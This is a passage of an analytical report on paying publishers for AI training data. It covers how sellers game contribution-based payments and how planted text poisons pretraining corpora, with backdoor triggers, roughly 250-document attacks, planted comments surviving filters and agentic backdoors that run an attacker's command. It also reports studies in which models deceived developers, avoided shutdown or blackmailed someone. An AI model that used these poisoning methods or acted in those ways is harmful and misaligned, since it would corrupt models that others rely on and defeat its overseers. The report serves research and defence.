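The remedy did not reduce the gain from clean splits, in which the accounts hold different data and nothing looks like a copy. A seller that divided its data among three accounts received 1.60 times its honest payment under the ordinary rule and 1.61 times under the remedy. To stop this, a developer has to know who owns the accounts, for example through identity checks or licence records. That is practical when contracting with a newspaper group but would be difficult with anonymous websites.

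Deciding what counts as a variant can also be hard. A rule that is too strict misses rephrased copies, while one that is too loose groups independent writers together, so the developer underpays them. In a test on news articles, a similarity threshold of 0.90 caught the variants, but at 0.95 the attacker received 1.78 times its honest payment. On photographs, 0.90 and all stricter thresholds worked. A developer would therefore have to tune the threshold for each kind of data, and thousands of similar but honest puncture guides would be an especially awkward case.

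Charging for accounts would help, since each extra account earns less than the one before. In the $12 example, the second account earns the provider another $2 and the third another $1, so a fee above $2 per extra account would make splitting unprofitable. But charging the same fee for first accounts would keep out honest writers who expect to earn less than $2.

### Valuations as prices

Sellers may also have to tell a buyer what their data costs to produce, and they can lie about that. Suppose a writer can supply a long puncture guide, which costs $2 to produce, or a short one, which costs $1. The long guide is worth $10 to a developer. The short guide and another seller's photographs are worth $12 together. The photographs cost $4 to supply and are worth $5 alone. The developer chooses the option with the greatest value after subtracting the sellers' reported costs.

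If everyone is honest, the developer buys the long guide, which has a net value of $8, against $7 for the short guide and photographs together. Under leave-one-out pricing, the writer receives $10 − $5 = $5 and makes a profit of $3. If the writer instead reports costs of $5 for the long guide and $2.50 for the short one, the long guide's net value appears to be $5 and the combination's $5.50, so the developer buys the short guide and the photographs. The writer now receives $12 − $5 = $7 for $1 of work, and the profit doubles to $6. The lie raises the writer's profit because the payment includes the value of combining the guide with the photographs but doesn't subtract the cost of the photographs.

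Fan and colleagues proved that sellers can gain by misreporting their costs under leave-one-out pricing, and argue that the same is true of Shapley pricing. They suggest using older payment rules from auction theory instead. One of these, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, pays each seller the benefit it brings to everyone else, net of the other sellers' costs. Under this rule, the writer in the example would do better by being honest, receiving $9 and making $7 instead of receiving $7 and making $6. But the developer would pay $9 for a guide that leave-one-out pricing valued at $5. The rule also assumes that the buyer knows what the data is worth, so it doesn't protect against altered text.

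### Choosing the test

All these measures of contribution, apart from the memorisation score, depend on *V*, and someone has to choose the test behind it. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, calculated Shapley values for training examples, then added random noise to the validation set (the examples used to measure performance) and recalculated the values. They moved towards zero, and fewer were positive, so some sellers would have lost their payments although their data hadn't changed. The study used very simple models that classify each example by its nearest neighbours, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a language model.

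The choice of the test's subject matters more. If the test consists of school science questions, a guide to finding a slow puncture is worth almost nothing, and a page of exam questions with worked answers is worth a lot. Even an accurate contribution measure based on MMLU would rate leaked MMLU questions highly, as DCLM's classifier wrongly does, because training on them does raise the model's MMLU score.

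The developer could use a secret test and change it often, though regular payments would gradually reveal which subjects it covered. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues that any one task shows only part of what data does. It measures influence without choosing a task, using copies of the model saved during training. That removes one target for gaming, but Matlin and colleagues point out that moving a model towards its final state doesn't prove that a document taught it anything useful.

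### Fewer tricks or different ones?

Paying for contribution would mostly change how publishers game the system. They would have less reason to imitate textbook style or publish the same advice a thousand times, and more reason to open extra accounts, write text that models predict badly, and work out what is on the test. Gaming would probably be harder, because nobody outside the company can see what a draft would do to its next model, whereas anyone can check a draft against FineWeb-Edu's classifier in seconds. But the Outlier Attack succeeded without access to the contribution scores.

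The evidence on both sides comes from small models, and no one has shown that either these attacks or the measures work on a full pretraining run. Exact leave-one-out values would resist most cosmetic changes, but they take too much compute to calculate for individual pages, and the estimates that need less compute overvalue odd text.

Paying for measured contribution is much more practical with a few large sellers. A developer that buys archives from 20 publishers under contract knows who they are, so it is difficult for one publisher to pose as several. The developer could train one small model on everything and 20 more that each leave out one archive, repeat the runs to average out chance, and pay each publisher according to how much worse the model does without its archive. The publishers would still have to trust the developer's choice of test, and a blogger with one excellent page would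 get nothing.

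## Can planted text pass the filters and change a model?

Some writers, like the tyre sealant manufacturer described earlier, want to get text past a developer's filters and also change what the model recommends. Placing text in a training corpus to change how a model behaves is called data poisoning. Security researchers have measured how much planted text passes a developer's filters and how much it changes a model, so their experiments give some idea of what a motivated writer could achieve.

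### From the web into a dataset

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could do so. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. Many of the addresses belonged to domains that had expired, so anyone could buy them and change what later developers would download. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets that each list hundreds of millions of images. Common Crawl stores copies of pages, so text corpora that use its archive don't have this weakness.

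Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a snapshot can preserve a false edit even if editors remove it from the live site an hour later. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits to estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they did not account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

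### Effects that outlast post-training

Even if planted text reaches the corpus, post-training might undo its effects. To test this, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, as a developer would.

Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. Two of these were backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a trigger phrase appears. One made the model produce gibberish, and the other made it repeat text that a user might want to keep private. The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not last.

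Only the remaining attack would interest the sealant manufacturer. It needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked about the subject. The planted text favored one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson ones, or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. After post-training, the models still tended to give the planted answer a higher probability than its opposite, and one told a user that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

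In a corpus the size of FineWeb, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens. At the earlier price of $5 per million tokens, a language model could write that much for $75,000. Publishing it would be harder, because it would fill about 15 million pages, and they would all have to pass the filters. The gibberish attack still worked with a hundredth as much planted text, but the researchers didn't try smaller amounts for product preferences. They also added the poisoned documents directly to the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have survived filtering.

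### Why 250 documents were enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage of poisoned text in a training set may not matter much. If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage, they would need more documents as training sets grew. The researchers trained 72 models, counting repeated runs, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set.

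Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

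The trigger Souly and colleagues used was a phrase that ordinary text almost never contains, so the clean documents probably did little to counter the effect of the planted ones. The web already contains plenty of opinions about tyre sealants, so their result doesn't show that 250 favorable reviews could make a chatbot recommend one. They also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and again the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the training data. But further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor, and they didn't test whether either one would survive post-training.

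Adding clean text can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers. The prompts for these lists mentioned the name Michael, and the model that wrote them had instructions to answer everything in German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts without the name, it answered 72% of questions mentioning Michael in German. The contrast with the clean lists seems to have let the model connect German with the name instead of with lists of numbers. The experiment involved only fine-tuning, so the effect may differ in pretraining. Clarke and colleagues warn that safety methods that check or filter a set of training data in isolation could miss such an attack.

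### Planted comments

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete test so far of whether planted text gets through a real filtering pipeline. The paper looks beyond Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. It focuses on comment sections, where people can add text to pages they don't own.

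The researchers split a comment's journey into three steps. They first scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting on real websites, they then replaced the existing comments in archived pages with planted ones, each a question and answer averaging 37.5 words. The extraction program kept 71.9% of these. Finally, they put the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. The mechanical rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, for an overall survival rate of 5.5%. The chance that a randomly chosen page would carry a planted comment into the corpus is therefore

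0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 planted comments into a corpus, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comments. Both figures are probably too low, because only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account, according to the paper's breakdown by comment platform, and an archived page doesn't show what spam protection the live site uses. Other developers' filters might be stricter or more lenient than Dolma 3's.

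Pages that kept their original comments survived the filters 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues don't consider significantly different from the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. The filters' scores seem to have depended on the page as a whole and very little on the planted comment. One test comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page containing it scored only 0.003 for quality, but that was about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

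Graf and colleagues used the same method to rule out adverts as a route into the corpus. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's archived pages and found no text adverts, because advertising networks load adverts only when someone opens the page in a browser.

After pages passed the filters, the researchers had a language model paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and trigger phrases in 6.7%, but claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3%. A developer should expect roughly this result from a model instructed to preserve content, since it tends to remove odd strings but keep fluent sentences, including ones that praise a product.

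Graf and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could learn to write comments that survive the pipeline more often. A language model wrote comments for goals such as spreading a false medical claim, then revised them over several rounds based on which ones got through. The survival rate did not rise significantly.

### Writing the whole page

That result may not apply to the writers a payment scheme would attract, because they control the whole page, not just a few lines of comments. In the earlier example, a 500-word puncture guide needed 73 well-chosen extra words to pass DCLM's classifier. An average planted comment has room for about half that many, and it also has to deliver its message. If the guide fails a mechanical rule because most of its lines are short, a comment can do little to fix that, but the guide's author can rewrite every line. Restyling whole pages does raise their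 scores, as the Wikipedia-style rewriting showed.

A commenter's best option is to choose a page that would pass the filters anyway. Revising the comment doesn't help the commenter choose one, so the null result is weak evidence of how well an author could do by revising a page.

In their study of crawler tarpits, Zhang and colleagues also collected whole pages of prose from the service that serves deliberately faulty code to AI crawlers. Of the 158 texts they checked by hand, 69.6% contained at least one error. One was a baseball report about the nonexistent Fort Worth Astros. DCLM's classifier rated 42.6% of the service's texts above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from Common Crawl. A classifier like FineWeb-Edu's gave the faulty texts an average score of 1.21, and ordinary FineWeb pages 1.14. Much of the faulty text reads like technical documentation, which probably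 explains its high scores.

The rest of the pipeline was less favorable to the faulty text. FineWeb's pipeline kept 13.0% of it and 8.7% of raw crawled pages. But only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English, so the pipeline must have kept a larger share of real English pages, perhaps around 30%. Most of the rejected faulty texts failed a rule that most words must contain a letter. That rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often, so it wasn't detecting the errors, and an author who knew about it could easily comply.

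Some text of this kind has already reached real datasets. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three websites that serve generated text to crawlers. Common Crawl had also stored 36 pages from a tarpit in two of the 2025 crawls that FineWeb includes, and the researchers found one of those pages in FineWeb. It contained the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

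### What the comments did to a model

Graf and colleagues then measured how planted comments affect a model trained on them. They chose three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they planted 40 short passages favoring one brand and used 20 others for testing. The score is how often the model assigns a higher probability to a sentence favoring the promoted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped, so an unbiased model should score about 50%.

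The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 71.5% when planted passages made up 0.1% of its training tokens, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. After ordinary instruction tuning on clean data, the gap fell from 19.0 points to 2.6.

| Model size | Planted share of tokens | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
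| 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

A remaining shift of 2.6 points would be worth little to a sealant manufacturer. Some of it may also be chance, since there were only 20 test passages per pair. When the researchers removed the labels marking the passages as questions and answers, the shift in the largest model after post-training disappeared.

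Before post-training, the number of planted tokens seems to matter more than their share of the training data, as in the results of Souly and colleagues. The 65-million-parameter model with a planted share of 0.01% and a 709-million-parameter model with a share of 0.001% both trained on roughly 270,000 planted tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. Another such pair, with between 500,000 and 600,000 planted tokens each, matches less well, with shifts of 16.0 and 11.2 points.

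At the lowest dose, the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on the equivalent of about 10,000 short planted comments. If the effect depends on the planted text's share of the corpus, reproducing it in a modern corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take about 3 million comments that survive the filters. But 10,000 might be enough, at least before post-training, if the effect depends on the number of comments.

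It isn't clear how much post-training would protect a large model. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, it removed more of the effect as models grew. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite for a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command. They planted documents amounting to 0.1% of the training tokens, then put the models through clean post-training that included reinforcement learning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 13.1% of requests containing the trigger. The figure was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 92.7% at 4 billion.

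With a rarer trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. With 2,500 planted documents, or 0.0005% of the training tokens, it was 1.4%. The 1.4% figure is weak evidence about how few documents are enough, because it comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many planted documents gave 0.8%.

The results may conflict because clean post-training gives a model a lot of practice at answering ordinary questions but few examples that would correct its response to an unusual trigger. They may also conflict because Hu and colleagues planted documents on thousands of topics, while Graf and colleagues reused the same 40 passages for each pair of brands. At the highest dose, Graf's largest model must have seen each passage about 25,000 times, so it may have learned the wording more than the preference. Zhang and colleagues, whose planted product comparisons were also more varied,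 found that the preferences outlasted post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. A manufacturer with a language model could vary its text cheaply, so it could probably achieve more than 2.6 points.

Hu and colleagues also found that documents in ordinary prose were much more effective than imitation chat transcripts, which achieved only 3.2% in the largest model under the same conditions. This makes filtering harder, because a developer can search for chat transcripts in unlikely places, but filters are designed to keep ordinary prose. However, the researchers added their documents to FineWeb after its filters had run, so nobody knows how many would have passed.

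### Propaganda for chatbots

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence AI systems by publishing text in bulk. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network writes nothing original and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a language model whose developers tried to remove Russian propaganda from its training data, cites an estimate that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

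Few people seem to read the network's sites. The technology news site The Decoder reports that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be writing for chatbots instead of people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". Having few readers fits that explanation, but it would also fit a badly run propaganda operation that republishes articles automatically because it costs almost nothing.

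Tests of whether the network has influenced chatbots disagree. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and they repeated the stories about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov and Makhortykh, 2025) found little evidence of grooming. Working from Manchester and Bern, Alyukov, Makhortykh and their colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to UTS (2025), a page from the University of Technology Sydney. The page's author also asked ChatGPT and Copilot two of NewsGuard's questions, and both called the stories false.

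The second study deserves somewhat more trust because its method is public. NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its method, according to Riddle, a website about Russian affairs. The academics asked each question four times on different computers to allow for variation in the answers. But 13 questions is still a small sample, and different questions could have changed either result.

Alyukov and Makhortykh suggest that chatbots may cite these sites because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If the only page about a rumour in a small Ukrainian town belongs to the Pravda network, a chatbot that searches for the rumour will find that page. A propagandist could still look for such gaps on purpose, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing so. Lawfare, a website on law and national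 security, distinguishes deliberate grooming from cases in which a false story spreads so widely that chatbots pick it up anyway, though a wrong answer looks the same in both cases.

None of these tests shows that the network changed a model through pretraining. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article has probably just retrieved it. NewsGuard itself, quoted by Meduza (2025), says the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Retrieval is also cheaper and faster for most propaganda, as it is for the sealant manufacturer, and a false story about this week's news may be stale before the next model appears. Deduplication should remove many of the network's articles, since they are copies.

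Still, an article published for retrieval may also end up in a training corpus at no extra cost to the propagandist. Its claims can also get there through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles often cite the network. If an editor repeats a false claim from one of the network's sites, the claim becomes part of a Wikipedia article, which a quality filter is much more likely to keep than the original.

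Planted text probably has the most influence in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched FineWeb's web data for outlets listed in a database of state media and found that they supplied up to 17.8% of the Uyghur text. Most of those outlets presumably write for human readers rather than to pass quality filters, but a developer training a model in Uyghur has few other pages to choose from. A stricter quality threshold could increase state media's share, because these outlets tend to publish fluent, well-edited prose.

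## What could filter-pleasing text do to the values a model absorbs?

No published study seems to have trained a language model on text written to score well on a quality filter and then measured the model's values, meaning its stable tendencies in what it recommends, endorses, refuses and is honest about. Yu and Xiong trained models on pages that another model had rewritten for a higher quality score, but tested them only on benchmarks.

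The closest experiment on values compared ordinary sources of text. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained one-billion-parameter model and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. The sources included FineWeb-Edu, text selected by DCLM's classifier, generated textbook passages, and examples of unsafe answers with criticism of them. All the copies then went through the same post-training. Tests of personality, values and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) found no stable differences between them. The sycophancy ranking changed when the researchers scored the same kind of test differently.

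The copies did differ in how well their refusals survived further training. After instruction tuning, they all refused about the same share of harmful requests. The next stage, which trained them to give answers that an AI judge had rated as better, lowered refusals by 32 percentage points in the FineWeb-Edu copy and by 24 in the copy that had trained on safety text. DCLM's text gave no such protection, and the textbook passages gave some on two of the three tests. The advantage of the safety text was 9.1 points when 500 million tokens of it followed 49 billion tokens of earlier training, but only about 0.5 when the same tokens followed 4 trillion.

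This is mildly reassuring, since switching from one filter's text to another's made no measurable difference to the models' values. But the people who wrote those pages had never heard of the filters, and none of the six sources was unfiltered web text. The case for worrying about values therefore has to combine separate findings, some much firmer than others, about the writing that filters select, how text changes when its producers compete for approval, and what models absorb from pretraining.

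### Whose writing passes

Quality filters rate some people's English higher than others'. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), researchers ran a copy of GPT-3's quality filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American school newspapers. They expected schools in wealthier areas to publish more formal, professional prose. The filter tended to give higher ratings to articles from wealthier and more urban areas.

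Other kinds of filter have similar problems. *AboutMe*, a later study by Lucy and colleagues, found that filters meant only to identify English can exclude people who speak non-standard varieties of it. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in open pretraining corpora. A list of banned words that developers used to filter C4, an older corpus, removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language.

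*SLAyiNG* (2025) suggests that quality filters, rather than filters for offensive language, may be why models handle slang badly. The researchers collected examples of queer slang and tested how well a one-billion-parameter model predicted them. The model did worse on terms whose examples had low quality scores, but toxicity scores made no significant difference. This is only a correlation, and sentences with low scores might be harder to predict whatever the model had trained on.

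Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on pages from Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. A quality classifier that used pages linked from Reddit as its good examples removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. A list of banned words removed more mentions of Western women (4.2%) than of Western men (2.3%). Part of that gap comes from pornography, which a developer may have good reason to remove. These figures describe the people mentioned in the text, who may not have written it.

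The same experiment found that a quality score is a poor guide to whether text is harmful. The Reddit-based classifier kept 55% of all the sentences tested, but 69% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. Flagged sentences therefore became about a quarter more common in the remaining text. Some were probably harmless, since one word list's most frequent matches included "married to", but a developer still can't rely on a quality filter to remove abuse.

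There is good evidence that filters select by style, and that this affects some groups more than others, but much less evidence that they select by opinion. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.6 and 6.2 to one in every corpus it examined. But the corpora had very similar political content overall, and different filtering methods seemed to change it only a little.

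Payment would strengthen the selection by style. At present, a filter can drop a page of puncture advice written in dialect, but the page stays on the web, where a developer with a different filter can still find it. If the author could earn money by having a language model rewrite the advice in textbook English, the original might disappear, and then no developer could collect the dialect version.

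Payment would also help writers who already score well to publish more. Suppose two groups of writers each publish 100 pages a month, and a filter accepts 40 from one group and 20 from the other. Each accepted page earns $0.50, and every dollar earned lets a group publish one more page a month from then on. The favoured group's output grows by 20% a month and the other's by 10%. After ten months, the favoured group's lead in accepted pages has grown from twice as many to nearly five times as many, though neither group's writing has changed in quality. The growth rates are invented, and real writers have other sources of income, but any scheme that pays by score would tend to widen the gap in this way.

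### Writing for approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how training a language model to win over an audience affects its honesty. They gave the model a real product description, a politician's biography or a news article, and had it write competing sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. A small OpenAI model played twenty readers, who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the versions that most readers had chosen. In the variant shown below, they also trained it to predict what the readers thought of each version.

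They repeated this with two open eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama. GPT-4o then checked the messages for claims that misrepresented the source. A model that gained nothing from training would win 50% of contests against its earlier self.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
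| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts also increased for both models. Altogether, nine of the ten measures got worse, all except Llama's false claims on social media. The models made more false claims overall even though they were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

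The paper's abstract, whose figures are often quoted, pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. Its election figures come from different models. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is correctly paired with a 7.5% gain, but it is an increase from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%.

The simulated readers seem to have been realistic enough for the sales task. When El and Zou tested pairs of pitches on real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons. However, Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while barely winning more customers. Some of the increase in false claims may therefore come from the training itself rather than from any advantage in lying.

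A quality classifier differs from this audience in ways that could make things better or worse. It doesn't vote or buy products, so there is no reason to expect it to reward outrage or flattery. DCLM's classifier rewards text that sounds like a chatbot's answer, and FineWeb-Edu's rewards text that sounds like teaching material. A publisher writing for either would probably produce something duller and more respectable than the campaign statements in El and Zou's study.

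On the other hand, the false claims in the experiment weren't penalized because the readers saw only the messages, not the original product description or article. A classifier also scores only the text it is given, so a page's score stays the same even after customers discover that the case isn't silicone and leave bad reviews. When Yu and Xiong stopped rewarding their rewriting model for faithfulness, its pages drifted from the meaning of the originals. That fits this explanation, though nobody counted how many of the changes were false.

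I expect this drift wherever a judge can't check facts, but the evidence that it would happen with a pretraining classifier is moderate at best.

### What models absorb from pretraining text

The best evidence that pretraining text can change a model's values comes from text about AI itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For two of the models, they added generated documents, such as news articles, stories and textbook chapters, which made up about 1% of the training text. These documents showed AI systems behaving well in difficult situations for one model, and badly for the other. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers intended, for example by deceiving them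 or avoiding a shutdown.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| 1% stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% of well-chosen text did more than removing the 9% of documents that a blocklist flagged as about AI. Much of the difference survived post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model with bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training.

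Later experiments give conflicting results on how far such effects reach. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's models on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about admirable AIs. In a test where an AI could blackmail someone to get its way, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They report that improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning.

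OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much weaker results. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. The documents still made some difference on Tice and colleagues' questions. But on tests where the model acted as an agent, it made no significant difference overall whether the documents showed good behaviour or bad, or whether the model had trained on them at all.

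The experiments used different documents and different post-training, so they don't directly contradict each other. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a game in which a model assigns trading runs to ships' crews, and trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about a charter for sharing the work fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored saving money cut this to 13%.

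Documents can therefore determine how a model behaves where post-training leaves that open, but a few direct examples can override their effect. The model that did not follow the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so asking a model about its values may not reveal what it will do.

Leaving text out of pretraining may have a longer-lasting effect. The ordinary model that Tice and colleagues used came from an earlier project, in which researchers also trained models of the same size without text about biological threats. Those models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as existing post-training safeguards had lasted. But they could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt.

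This result concerns technical knowledge, which may be harder to restore than an attitude. But it suggests that if payment drove dialects or frank accounts of failed repairs off the web, brief post-training might not fully replace them.

For ordinary subjects, most of the evidence is correlational. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found a correlation of 0.91 between the political stances in Olmo 3's training text and those of the model before post-training. Instruction tuning raised it only to 0.96. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' political leanings and their post-training data, which also suggests the leanings start earlier.

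There is strong evidence that models absorb behaviour from text that describes how an AI behaves, and reasonable evidence that they absorb political stances. A padded guide to punctures doesn't describe an AI's behaviour or take a political stance, so the weakest part of the argument is the claim that a model would learn something about honesty from millions of such guides.

### Tone, brands and opinions

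Filter-pleasing text could plausibly make a model sound more certain than it should. Someone who has tested a repair might write, "It worked on my bike, but I only tried it twice." That sentence helps readers decide how much to trust the advice, and gives a model an example of matching confidence to evidence. If it lowers the page's score, a writer paid by that score has a reason to cut it. Anyone could test whether such sentences lower scores by adding them to a few thousand pages and running the pages through the public classifiers, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

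Commercial favouritism has a clearer motive. A payment scheme could even cover the cost of advertising. At the earlier price of half a cent a page, the sealant manufacturer could generate 15 million pages praising its product for $75,000. If a developer accepted a tenth of them and paid $0.50 for each, the manufacturer would receive $750,000.

Those pages might have little effect on the finished model, since post-training removed most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues had planted in their largest model. But developers are unlikely to write post-training examples about tyre sealant. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 behaved badly in their tests because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with few examples of tool use, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. A preference between two sealants could survive post-training for a similar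 reason.

Models might also come to express a narrower range of views, though less directly. Favouring encyclopaedic style doesn't favour one side of a question, because people can argue either side in equally good textbook prose. The risk comes more from how publishers would produce the text. If thousands of them used the same few language models to rewrite their pages, they might also pass on those models' opinions and habits of argument. A filter that removes similar documents would catch some of these pages, but not those that express the same opinion in different words.

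### Would post-training fix it?

Post-training gives developers a strong defence, especially against problems they know about. It took only 164 examples to override the charter, which the model had learned from 190 million tokens. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on realistic scenarios improved good behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, including in subjects that the training hadn't covered. If that holds generally, a developer wouldn't need to train the model separately on subjects such as sealant.

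It doesn't always hold. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model on five of the charter's seven rules, it followed the other two only 53% of the time, even though it had trained on documents about all seven. A model that hadn't trained on the documents did worse, at 19%. A developer also has to notice a slant before correcting it, and a mild preference for buying things is harder to notice than blackmail.

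### Slants that cancel out

Another reason for optimism is that paid writers would have different aims. If one manufacturer praises its own sealant and a rival does the same, a model may end up with no strong preference. Suppose 10,000 publishers each slant their pages by about 10 points on some scale, in random directions. The average slant would be only about

10 / √10,000 = 0.1 points

This works only if the publishers are independent, and a single company with thousands of websites would count as one publisher. It also fails when all the publishers have the same incentive. If payment by score pushes all 10,000 publishers two points towards sounding confident, the average moves by two points however many there are. Rival sealant manufacturers' biases about which brand to buy may cancel out, but the manufacturers all want people to buy sealant, and nobody makes much money from telling people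 to patch the tube they already have.

### Paying for careful text

Payment could also improve a model's values. Someone who tests repairs and reports the failures has to buy tyres and give up time, and might publish more if a developer paid for both. Adding careful text doesn't seem to harm a model's abilities much. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found no obvious loss from including safety text early in training, and some signs of a gain. The good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* lowered average benchmark results by 2 to 4 points, though the researchers didn't have the budget for enough runs to tell how much of that was chance.

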